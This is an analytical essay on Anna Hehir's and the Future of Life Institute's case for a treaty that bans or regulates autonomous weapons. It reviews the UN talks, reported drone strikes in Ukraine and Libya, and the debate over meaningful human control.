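# Anna Hehir's case for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons

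## Anna Hehir, autonomous weapons and the UN talks

Anna Hehir leads work on military AI at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. She campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The treaty she wants would ban those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. This would still allow considerable autonomy. "There's going to be some autonomy in weapon systems in the future", she said in an April 2024 podcast interview, Axios' *Anna Hehir*. States have already adopted voluntary principles on these weapons, but she wants legally binding rules.

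### Her work and her public record

Hehir came to the subject through diplomacy. Her staff biography, Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Anna Hehir*, lists six years with the Australian foreign ministry as a policy officer at the embassy in France, a period at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva, and degrees from the University of Melbourne (French and Arabic) and Sciences Po in Paris (human rights and humanitarian action). It still gives her title as Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems, but she is now Head of Military AI Governance. The newer title appears with her April article for Tech Policy Press, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), and in FLI's September publication *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

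FLI was founded in 2014 and employs more than 35 people across the US and Europe. It drew wide attention in 2023 with an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause development. Its work on weapons is separate from this. The programme page, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, has several open letters, the largest with more than 34,000 signatures, and short films about a world in which such weapons have spread.

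Other products are for officials. Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) is a primer for diplomats new to the subject, with a history of the talks, a survey of states' positions and replies to common objections. The guide lists manufacturers from rival powers: Anduril in the US, Norinco in China, STM in Turkey, Elbit in Israel and Kalashnikov in Russia. Autonomous Weapons Watch is a public database of weapons companies are developing and selling. Hehir and her colleague Maggie Munro write *The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter* for policymakers, journalists and diplomats. It reached its 11th edition in May 2025, and the next issue in its feed is Munro and Hehir's *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (2026), from April 2026.

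FLI also lobbies at international meetings. Its *FLI March 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reports that Ariel Conn, then on its staff, presented a statement at the UN talks in Geneva in favour of a ban. In the spring of 2024, according to its *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, FLI supported a conference of West African states in Freetown, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave a keynote speech at a larger conference that Austria held in Vienna.

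Hehir's own public record is much smaller than that of her employer, FLI, and a good part of it is spoken. The two main pieces are the Axios interview and a May 2025 interview with the podcast Global Dispatches. There are also the April 2026 article, the newsletter she shares with Munro, a 2024 BBC Newsnight segment about escalation, and quotations in FLI's press releases. Interviews compress arguments, and there is some justification for filling the gaps from FLI's longer documents. Hehir often answered Axios in the first person plural, and in her 2026 article she described binding rules on human control as something FLI "has long campaigned for". The programme page and the Axios interview also draw much the same line between what to ban and what to regulate.

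But FLI published the guide in its own name, and its statement on the November 2026 conference, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), is entirely in the words of FLI's chair, Max Tegmark. He and Hehir also differ in tone. Tegmark declared that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians", while Hehir, when Axios asked her about terrorists, worried about "terrifying people into thinking that this is inevitable". FLI's documents are therefore good evidence of the policy she works to advance, but weaker evidence of how she would defend a particular step.

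### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Hehir told Axios that autonomous weapons are those that "can select, target, and engage without human intervention". She said they make the decision to kill without a human taking part. This definition depends on what the weapon does, so almost any hardware can qualify. Her examples include the loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. A cheaper example is a homemade device, a paintball gun or sentry gun with basic facial recognition. She also mentioned a submarine with autonomy built in, and the "loyal wingman", an aircraft that fights alongside crewed ones.

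The military drone that most people picture is remotely piloted. A human operator watches from a distance and decides to take a life, so the drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon may have the same airframe, camera and warhead, but it works differently between launch and strike. Before launch, people load it with a target profile, which is a pattern of sensor data such as a heat signature or a face. Once the weapon is active, its sensors scan the surroundings and its software compares the readings with the profile. A close enough match triggers the attack. The person who launches the weapon has approved a description of a target, but may not know at the time which particular person or vehicle will match it.

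A profile can be very crude. Hehir imagined rows of sentry guns along a border with no guards, where a person could die for "crossing a threshold or looking a particular way". A profile can also describe an object. Reuters reported in August 2026 that some armed forces already use fully autonomous anti-missile systems on warships, and an incoming missile is far easier to describe to a computer than a combatant is. These systems meet Hehir's first definition, though her explanation about the decision to kill fits them badly.

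There is good evidence that companies build and sell such weapons, but it is harder to establish whether anyone has used them against people. Hehir told Axios that the first use probably came in Libya in 2020, with a Turkish loitering munition called the Kargu. She also said that Russia and Ukraine were both using autonomous targeting, and she thought use in Gaza "highly probable". More than two years later, Reuters still knew of no use of fully autonomous weapons against human targets. Part of the difficulty is that a witness who sees a drone hit a truck cannot see whether a person approved the strike. Munro and Hehir concede in their newsletter that although outsiders can look for clues, such as a swarm or the lack of a stable data link, only the military that used the weapon can confirm how much autonomy it applied.

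Decision support systems use AI to recommend targets, and a human then approves or rejects the strike. They are not autonomous weapons by Hehir's definition, because a person still takes part. Yet much of her 2026 article is about them, particularly their use by the United States and Israel in Iran. She argues that approval given in seconds amounts to very little control. This is a serious point, but the treaty she calls for at the end of the article covers autonomous weapons, and evidence about software that advises a human does not automatically apply to weapons that operate without one.

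States have not agreed on a definition either. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe two disputes from 2025 over wording that affects which weapons a treaty would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most other states wanted to drop it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, because they feared a broader definition would include guided missiles. Most others, including the United Kingdom, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it and that adding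 "identify" would narrow the scope of the talks.

In its guide, the Future of Life Institute argues that the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons is not an obstacle to negotiations, since the states that banned cluster munitions began theirs without a definition and agreed on one at the end. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a definition before talks begin, but it doesn't make choosing one any easier.

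### The law and the forums

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers, among other things, to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh the civilian harm they expect from a strike against its military value. States agree that it applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. Russia and the United States, among others, hold that existing law is sufficient. International humanitarian law governs only armed conflict, so a police force or border agency that bought the same weapon would be subject to other rules, chiefly human rights law.

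The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes this body of law and helps to develop it, so governments give its views on new weapons unusual weight. It favours a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. So does much of civil society, represented mainly by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems; 2025), the coalition said it had demanded a binding treaty since its founding in 2013. The UN's leadership holds a similar view. Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament office, told UN Geneva (2025) that international law should ban machines with fully delegated power to take human life.

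None of these bodies can make a treaty, because only states can. Most of the states' talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the obvious product of the talks. By long-standing custom, the CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Hehir told Axios that the forum was "being held hostage by Russia and some other military states".

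In the UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, every UN member has a seat, including the dozens of countries that never joined the CCW, and resolutions pass by vote. Delegates there can also discuss matters such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups, which the CCW mostly leaves aside because it focuses on the law of war. Hehir had already argued in 2024 that the issue should move to the Assembly.

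### The talks from 2014 to August 2026

CCW members held their first meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014. A standing group of government experts took over in 2017, and in November 2019 the CCW adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In its guide, the Future of Life Institute counts the principles as the forum's main achievement, though they came after five years of meetings and create no new legal duties.

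The CCW's review conference of December 2021, which the guide's timeline dates a year late, then failed to agree on binding controls. Supporters of a treaty began to meet outside the CCW. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and more than 30 of them called for urgent negotiations. Caribbean, West African and Indo-Pacific meetings followed. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

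The first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons followed a month later, with 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. Those figures come from the First Committee, the body of all member states that deals with disarmament, which voted on the draft before the Assembly adopted it. The guide gives them as the Assembly's vote. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no. The resolution asked for views on how to address the problems that these weapons raise and committed nobody to negotiate, so the 164 votes can't be counted as support for a treaty. By FLI's tally, ten states opposed new law, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, but only two of the ten, India and Russia, had voted against the resolution.

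The CCW meanwhile gave its expert group a new mandate for 2024 to 2026. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft known as the rolling text, and delegates worked through it line by line over ten days of meetings in 2025.

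The General Assembly held informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, under a second resolution. Bruun and colleagues note that this was the first UN-mandated meeting on autonomous weapons at the organization's headquarters. Ninety-six states took part. Guterres and Spoljaric again called for binding law, and many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss human rights and the arming of non-state groups. But there was considerably less enthusiasm for the Assembly as a venue than for a treaty, and most delegations still regarded the CCW as the most suitable place for the work for the time being, with New York as a complement to Geneva.

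Support for formal negotiations grew over the following year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 CCW members that were ready to begin negotiating on the basis of the draft text. By the March 2026 session the number had passed 70, according to Munro and Hehir, who also counted 130 states in favour of a treaty in principle, compared with 119 in FLI's guide of August 2024. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that In den Bosch conceded states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline. In August 2026, a week before the expert group's last session, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, now asking states to open negotiations at the CCW's next review conference in November. Foulkes (2026) reported in *Killer robots* that the conference ended without binding rules.

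## Why she thinks these weapons need new limits

Most of Hehir's reasons are predictions about what will happen once armies use autonomous weapons widely. Another is a moral objection that would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake. She gave nearly all of these reasons in April 2024, and both the technology and the evidence have changed since then.

### Telling who may be attacked

A fighter can surrender simply by raising their hands or waving a white flag, Hehir told Axios. The law then protects them, and a human soldier can see that they have surrendered and hold fire. But if an autonomous weapon's target profile is a warm body in a trench, a fighter with raised hands may still match it, and the weapon would attack someone the law protects. She concluded that algorithms cannot determine in a split second who is a legitimate target, and compared the software to the vision systems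 in driverless cars.

This claim is still plausible for cheap drones, but it has weakened as a claim about what is possible. Current image models can recognise raised hands in a clear photograph. Recognising them through smoke, on the small computer that a disposable drone can carry, is much harder, and so is telling surrender from a trick. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). The computers in cheap drones are far less powerful than the ones that run those systems.

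Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who teach political theory and law, point out in Asia Times that a more accurate sensor does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which requires judgement about a particular situation. A commander can make that judgement before launch if the flight is short and the area well known, but it becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches on its own.

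Defenders of autonomy reply that machines may make fewer errors than soldiers. According to an Associated Press report quoted by Brewminate, the United States has argued at the Geneva talks that autonomy could improve the guidance of missiles and bombs and so make accidental strikes on civilians less likely. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, described the choice as one "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", according to Common Dreams. But better guidance does not show that a weapon should choose its own targets, because a weapon can be very good at hitting a target that a person chose. Neither Luckey nor Hehir compared error rates.

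The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes in its guide that later weapons may comply better with the law, after what could be a long period of indiscriminate attacks. But it also argues that a weapon good at telling people apart would be a better tool for genocide and targeted killing. FLI's case therefore does not depend on the weapons staying inaccurate, though Hehir's remarks about surrender largely depend on it.

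### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Hehir's example of first use, Libya in 2020, goes back to a UN report on the civil war there. According to Fortune (2021), the report said that a Kargu-2 drone had likely tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in one engagement. This does not establish that the drone killed anyone without a human decision. The setting is still relevant to her worry, because it is lawful to target fighters who are retreating but not those who are surrendering.

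The account from Bakhmut is more specific but comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). By his account, around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck. They sent back no video, so the Ukrainians later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. The story became public in June 2026. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Kokhanovskyy, as a drone maker, has a commercial interest in it.

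If the account is right, these soldiers were probably the first people killed by autonomous weapons. Kokhanovskyy said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed". With such settings, a weapon does not distinguish combatants from anyone else, so the people who pick the area have to. Raising their hands would not have saved anyone there. This closely matches Hehir's fear about surrender, although the cause would be the operators' choice, not a limit of the algorithm.

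The evidence is strongest for Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone exploded near a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been autonomous, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence. Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others of its type, and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was not encrypted, so the experts could see the stored terrain images it used to navigate and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe operators sent it to the gas station and left it to select the final target there, probably propane tanks.

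The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the deadly strike. The reporters could confirm the type of hardware, but the conclusion about this strike depends on investigators from one side of the war. Still, this kind of physical evidence is much better than a developer's recollection.

The strike less clearly illustrates bad target recognition. The drone failed to get round a building, missed its intended target and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On this account, the three people died because of a navigation failure, not because the software mistook them for soldiers. The intended target was also an object, so the case is compatible with Reuters' statement that it knew of no use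 of fully autonomous weapons against human targets, whereas Bakhmut, if confirmed, is not. But the drone had no contact with an operator, who might have seen people nearby and called off the attack.

### Data and trust

Software learns a target profile from examples, and Hehir told Axios that militaries do not have enough of them. An adversary will not hand over its data and may plant false data, and training exercises differ from real fighting. A weapon trained on a poor sample will misjudge what it detects in battle. Schwarz and Dorsey still considered conflict data scarce in 2026. Drone cameras have filmed the war in Ukraine for years, so the shortage has probably eased for common vehicles on that front. It will last longer for rare events such as surrender, and for wars that have not started.

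Later evidence supports her point about deception more strongly. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could work out what the drone had been trained to detect, and anyone with that information could use it to hide real targets and make false ones.

She also warned of automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine because they think it is smarter than they are. She mentioned military studies of it but named none. Speaking about decision support software, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf likewise told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without checking them. With an autonomous weapon, the bias would have to cause harm earlier, when a commander decides where to release the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) suggests that the bias may also weaken as people gain experience with AI.

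### The child example

Some militaries say they can program weapons to follow humanitarian law. Hehir responded with the example of a child who takes part in hostilities. The law may allow a soldier to shoot the child, because civilians lose their protection while they fight. "But a human soldier would never do that", she said, because of "our ethical morals".

Unlike the argument about surrender, this one holds even if the weapon identifies the child correctly and applies the law perfectly, because it would still kill where a decent person would refuse to. Better sensors and more data would not solve this problem, since the machine has made no technical error.

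But the claim is too strong as she put it. Her interviewer replied that human soldiers do kill children, and that machines might make more ethical decisions. Hehir did not answer this directly, but moved on to the related objection that machines could save lives by keeping soldiers off the battlefield. The interviewer's point does not refute the weaker claim that a human soldier *can* show mercy that the law does not require, even if many do not.

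An engineer could program the weapon never to attack anyone who looks like a child. If the recognition worked, that would deal with this example, but only because somebody had thought of it in advance, and mercy is often a response to something nobody foresaw. Some people also object to delegating the decision to kill to a machine, whatever the outcome. The UN Secretary-General has always considered it "morally repugnant", Izumi Nakamitsu told UN News (2025). This objection will not persuade someone who judges weapons only by how many people they wrongly kill, and no accuracy test could settle the disagreement.

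### Who answers for a death

The Future of Life Institute's guide also warns of what it calls an accountability gap. If an autonomous weapon kills more people than its users intended, or different people, judges may find it hard to hold anyone responsible for a war crime, because international criminal law generally requires intent. A person who launched the weapon at a kind of target can say they never meant to kill this victim, and the programmer is even further removed from the killing.

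In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) applies this to Zaporizhzhia, where the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The article also describes the opposing view, that commanders are already liable because they decide to deploy the weapon and must take precautions first. That view seems fairly strong for this strike. People chose a gas station in a city and sent a drone there that they could not call back. A court could judge those decisions without asking what the software was doing, much as it can judge an artillery crew that never sees its victims. The gap is more serious for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because less of what happens follows from a decision a court could examine.

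Unlawful attacks with these weapons may also be harder to prove. A weapon without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal notes, so an army can more easily deny an unlawful attack. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because the computer was unencrypted.

### Escalation at machine speed

Hehir's scenario for Taiwan starts with many autonomous weapons in the area and no people. One weapon makes an unexpected move. Weapons on the other side react at once, others react to them, and by the time commanders notice, two nuclear powers are fighting. The commanders may not know what data triggered the first shot. The Future of Life Institute calls this a "flash war" and expects surprises because militaries usually train such systems on classified data and nobody knows how they will interact with the enemy's. On 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre,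 a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, compared the danger to stock-market flash crashes, in which trading happens too fast for people to step in.

As evidence, the guide cites a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation. Yuna Wong, lead author of RAND's report on the game, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the players faced a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The guide quotes the finding that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation". The quotation is accurate, but the guide refers to "wargame models", while RAND's summary describes insights from a single wargame and calls the report exploratory.

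The larger problem is that the guide uses the quotation to answer the claim that autonomous weapons will lead to fewer civilian deaths, while RAND's main findings concern deterrence and escalation. Those findings include the judgement that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis, but no count or estimate of civilian deaths. An unintended war would kill civilians, but comparing those deaths with the lives that precision might save requires knowing how likely such a war is, which cannot be determined from one wargame.

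A later experiment gave less cause for alarm. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how the players acted for a nuclear power facing a nuclear rival, whose moves the researchers had scripted to escalate. The researchers told only one randomly chosen group how far the rival had adopted AI. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation, but after large conventional strikes, the players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses.

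The experiment does not refute Hehir. It varied what people knew about a rival's AI, and people made all the players' decisions, so it could not show whether autonomous weapons would act faster than people could respond. It also had so few players that it could have missed a real difference. But CSIS fairly complains that earlier work on the subject relied on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames and never tested its hypotheses. It is reasonable to fear accidental clashes between autonomous weapons. Hehir moved quickly from such clashes to nuclear war, but that escalation is much less certain because leaders would still have to choose it.

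### Cheap weapons and rivals

Hehir replied to the claim that machines save soldiers' lives by arguing that they also make war easier to wage. A government that expects few casualties of its own has less reason to hold back. This reasoning is plausible, but it also applies to missiles and remotely piloted drones. Autonomy adds to the effect mainly because a state that doesn't need a pilot for every drone can send many more. Hehir asserted, but did not show, that "more people are going to get killed." Whether that is true depends on how many extra wars there would be and how many lives the machines would save in each.

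Low prices also let the weapons spread. Hehir observed that the US Replicator programme, a plan to acquire thousands of cheap drones, relied on technology that other states could easily get. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost only a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. An armed group could probably buy one as well. Asked about terrorists, Hehir said that large-scale use "could have happened one or two years ago", a claim about opportunity, not about any known attack. She also warned that police forces and border agencies will adopt the weapons. The parts would work just as well for them, but she named no agency that had bought such a weapon.

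Armies also want autonomy because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Charter 97's *NYT* reports that Ukrainian units have begun to use drones that resist jamming and finish an attack without an operator. Hehir mentioned that radio jamming does not stop autonomous weapons, but she did not discuss this as a benefit. Armies can get part of that benefit while a person still chooses the target. Until recently, according to Meduza, they used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. This gets a drone through jamming near the target, but it does not help when jamming covers the whole route and the target moves.

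Axios asked Hehir whether the United States would lose a major military advantage if it held back on autonomous weapons while China went ahead. She replied, "It's not an arms race. It's a suicide race." She gave some support for this slogan, arguing that technology everyone can copy gives nobody a lasting lead, and that unpredictable weapons can turn on their owners, as she said states had recognised with biological and chemical weapons. The first point is a good argument against expecting superiority, but it leaves open what an army should do when its enemy has thousands of these weapons and it has none. The second depends on how strong the evidence is that the weapons are unpredictable, and developers are trying to make them more predictable.

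She also said that many militaries privately want rules, but she was relying on her own conversations with officials, so outsiders cannot check this. Schwarz and Dorsey argue that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from its own legal obligations. That is true, but a government that believes its weapon is lawful will not think this requires it to stop. Hehir's answer is therefore a much better reason for rivals to stop together than for one of them to stop alone.

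## What the treaty would ban and what it would regulate

To stop together, rivals would have to agree on which weapons to give up. Hehir favours the two-tier approach, in which a treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates all the others. She told Axios that a treaty should "ban weapons that can't be meaningfully controlled by humans and regulate those that can". She added that she meant the most unpredictable and risky weapons "and those that are targeting humans", which makes targeting people a second test alongside human control.

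The Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes both tests in its guide for diplomats. The guide's first tier covers "legally or ethically unacceptable systems", such as weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The second tier covers all other autonomous weapons, which would be subject to "time, spatial and geographical limits".

The treaty would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. A government would check whether people can meaningfully control any other autonomous weapon in the way they plan to use it, and the weapon would be illegal if they can't. Armed forces could use the weapons that remain legal, but only for a limited time and in a limited area. Hehir accepts this much autonomy, so a navy could keep a gun that shoots down missiles by itself.

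### Meaningful human control

Hehir did not tell Axios what makes control meaningful. The draft text from the CCW's group of government experts, which refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is much more detailed. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has measures that roughly cover what people must know about a weapon, how they must limit it and whether they can stop it.

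The people responsible have to know what the weapon is likely to do. Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations and train commanders and operators to understand what each weapon can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots also treats an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as a key part of meaningful human control.

They also have to limit in advance the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for instance by learning as it flies. Finally, they need a way to stop it. But the draft asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, so a drone with no radio link could pass if it had a timer.

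None of this requires anyone to watch the weapon throughout an attack. A machine-made transcript of the September 2026 session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the ICRC's view that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore argued against requiring constant control on the practical ground that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, which is too little time for an operator to make a useful judgement. People have to control such a system earlier, when they decide where to switch it on and what it may shoot at.

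In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Israel complained that "human judgement and control", as a single phrase, could easily be read as continuous supervision. The chair's compromise in September was "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only the judgement. Human Rights Watch asked states to apply the word to both in its statement that week, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text explained that humans exercise the control.

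Critics also say that the standard of "meaningful" control is too vague. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) points out that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote the targeting code long before the battle. He also finds the idea too passive, since an operator can have a kill switch and never think about using it. He suggests "mindful" control, which requires the user to pay attention and make a deliberate judgement.

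The point about passivity is good, but a court would find attentiveness at least as hard to measure as control. The proposal also suits weapons that wait for approval better than weapons that have already been launched. One of his examples is an interface that makes the user check for civilians before approving an attack on a particular target.

The draft's measures address vagueness better, but only partly. They contain no numbers, and the ICRC itself noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Legal rules often lack numbers, including the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive. Still, a commander could argue that a ten-hour search over a whole province was appropriate in context, and another state would have trouble proving otherwise. Russia wants to leave even more to each state. Its delegate said in September that states should choose their own forms and methods of control,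 according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting.

FLI's guide cites the cluster munitions talks and the Biological Weapons Convention to show that definitions can be settled late. States signed the convention while they still disagreed about what counted as a weapons-grade agent. But settling definitions late also gives states room to negotiate exemptions. The final definition in the cluster munitions treaty left out some advanced weapons that release a few guided submunitions, and states that build autonomous weapons would probably seek a similar exemption.

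### Why there is a separate ban on targeting people

The ban on targeting people would cover some weapons that even a good control test could allow. One example is an automatic gun covering a fenced strip of ground. Soldiers have tested it and know what it does, they limit its use to an hour at a time, and they can turn it off from a nearby post, so it could well pass the control test. It would still shoot a person because a sensor reading matched a target profile, and only a ban on targeting people would rule it out. A drone that hunts trucks across a province for a day doesn't target people, but it would fail the control test because nobody can foresee what it will hit.

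The most practical reason for this ban is the risk to people who are surrendering. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, which protects civilians and also combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, a standard that a gun cannot meet if it fires whenever it detects a match.

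Another reason is dignity. "Algorithms should not target humans", Hehir told Axios. FLI's guide quotes a 2021 statement in which Brazil, Chile and Mexico said that letting algorithms make decisions on force without meaningful human control would violate human dignity.

Bias is another, weaker reason for a complete ban. Hehir worried about people at a border dying for "wearing particular clothing". Clothes and faces often indicate religion or ethnicity, so mistakes would harm some groups more than others. Engineers can reduce this bias with better data, and the December draft asked states to do so. But they can't prevent someone from deliberately choosing a target profile based on religion or ethnicity.

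### How FLI, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots differ

The ICRC's June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, has the same two tiers as FLI's guide. Stop Killer Robots describes its rules as prohibitions and positive obligations, meaning things states must do. In a statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to define autonomous weapons broadly and apply both kinds of rule within that definition.

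| | FLI | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control | Ban unpredictable weapons | Keep meaningful human control over the use of force |
| People as targets | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Limits on time and place | Limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale | Positive obligations, including an adequate understanding of effects |

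All of the proposals would ban weapons that target people. The ICRC and FLI word their requirements for control differently, but the result is usually the same, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has no useful control over it. However, a weapon that behaves very predictably but that nobody can call back might pass the ICRC's test and fail a strict version of FLI's.

The wording matters more in the second tier. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change while a weapon is searching. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. The ICRC's rule would prohibit an autonomous drone from ever attacking the bus, whereas FLI's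 guide mentions limits on time and place but none on types of target, so its wording would permit the attack if existing law allowed it.

### Sorting four weapons

All three organisations would ban a border sentry gun that fires at people on its own, however reliable it was. If the gun only raised an alarm and a guard decided whether to shoot, it would not be an autonomous weapon, and the treaty would not cover it.

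A warship's missile defence belongs in the second tier. Its targets are military by nature, and the crew can choose when to turn it on. The crew would not need to approve every shot, but they would have to keep it from firing at airliners, for example by switching it off near civilian air routes.

Whether the treaty would ban or regulate a weapon depends on how people use it as well as on its design. The treaty would regulate a loitering munition that searches for tanks over a small, well-known battlefield for twenty minutes, because its users can probably foresee what it will hit. It would ban the use of the same munition to search for anything with wheels over a town for several hours, because its users can't foresee what it will hit.

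The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Three people died, but if the drone was aiming for propane tanks, as the investigators thought probable, the ban on targeting people would not apply. Only the other ban, which depends on the control test, could cover it.

It is less clear whether the treaty would ban the drone. The operators could not call it back, but they had chosen the place and probably the kind of target, and the December draft would accept a self-destruct mechanism instead of a radio link. The best argument against the drone is that the operators could not foresee or limit the harm it would do at a gas station in a city. A simpler argument is that the attack would be unlawful under the ICRC's limit on targets, however well the software worked, because a propane tank at a gas station is not a military objective by nature.

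### Crews and software updates

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect a tank crew from weapons that target vehicles. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and those with a target profile that represents people. The wording about presence, proximity or contact comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. That treaty did not ban most anti-vehicle mines, so there is precedent for treating weapons that target people differently from weapons that target vehicles.

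Some of the reasons for the ban are also weaker when the target is a tank. Civilians rarely drive tanks, and software can recognise a tank more easily than it can recognise a combatant. But a crew that has climbed out to surrender could still die, and a target profile that covered all vehicles would include ambulances.

The argument from dignity has more trouble justifying a line between people and objects. If it is wrong for an algorithm to select a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it becomes acceptable when the soldier gets into a truck. Supporters can reply that the weapon attacks the truck as a military object and would attack it even if it were empty. That distinction is real, but it would make little difference to the soldier. The line is easier to defend as a way of reducing mistakes.

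A software update could enable an anti-tank drone to target people, and nobody could see the change from outside. The ICRC's wording helps a little because it covers weapons "designed or used" to target people. A state would therefore break the rule by using the drone this way, even if the manufacturer had built it for tanks.

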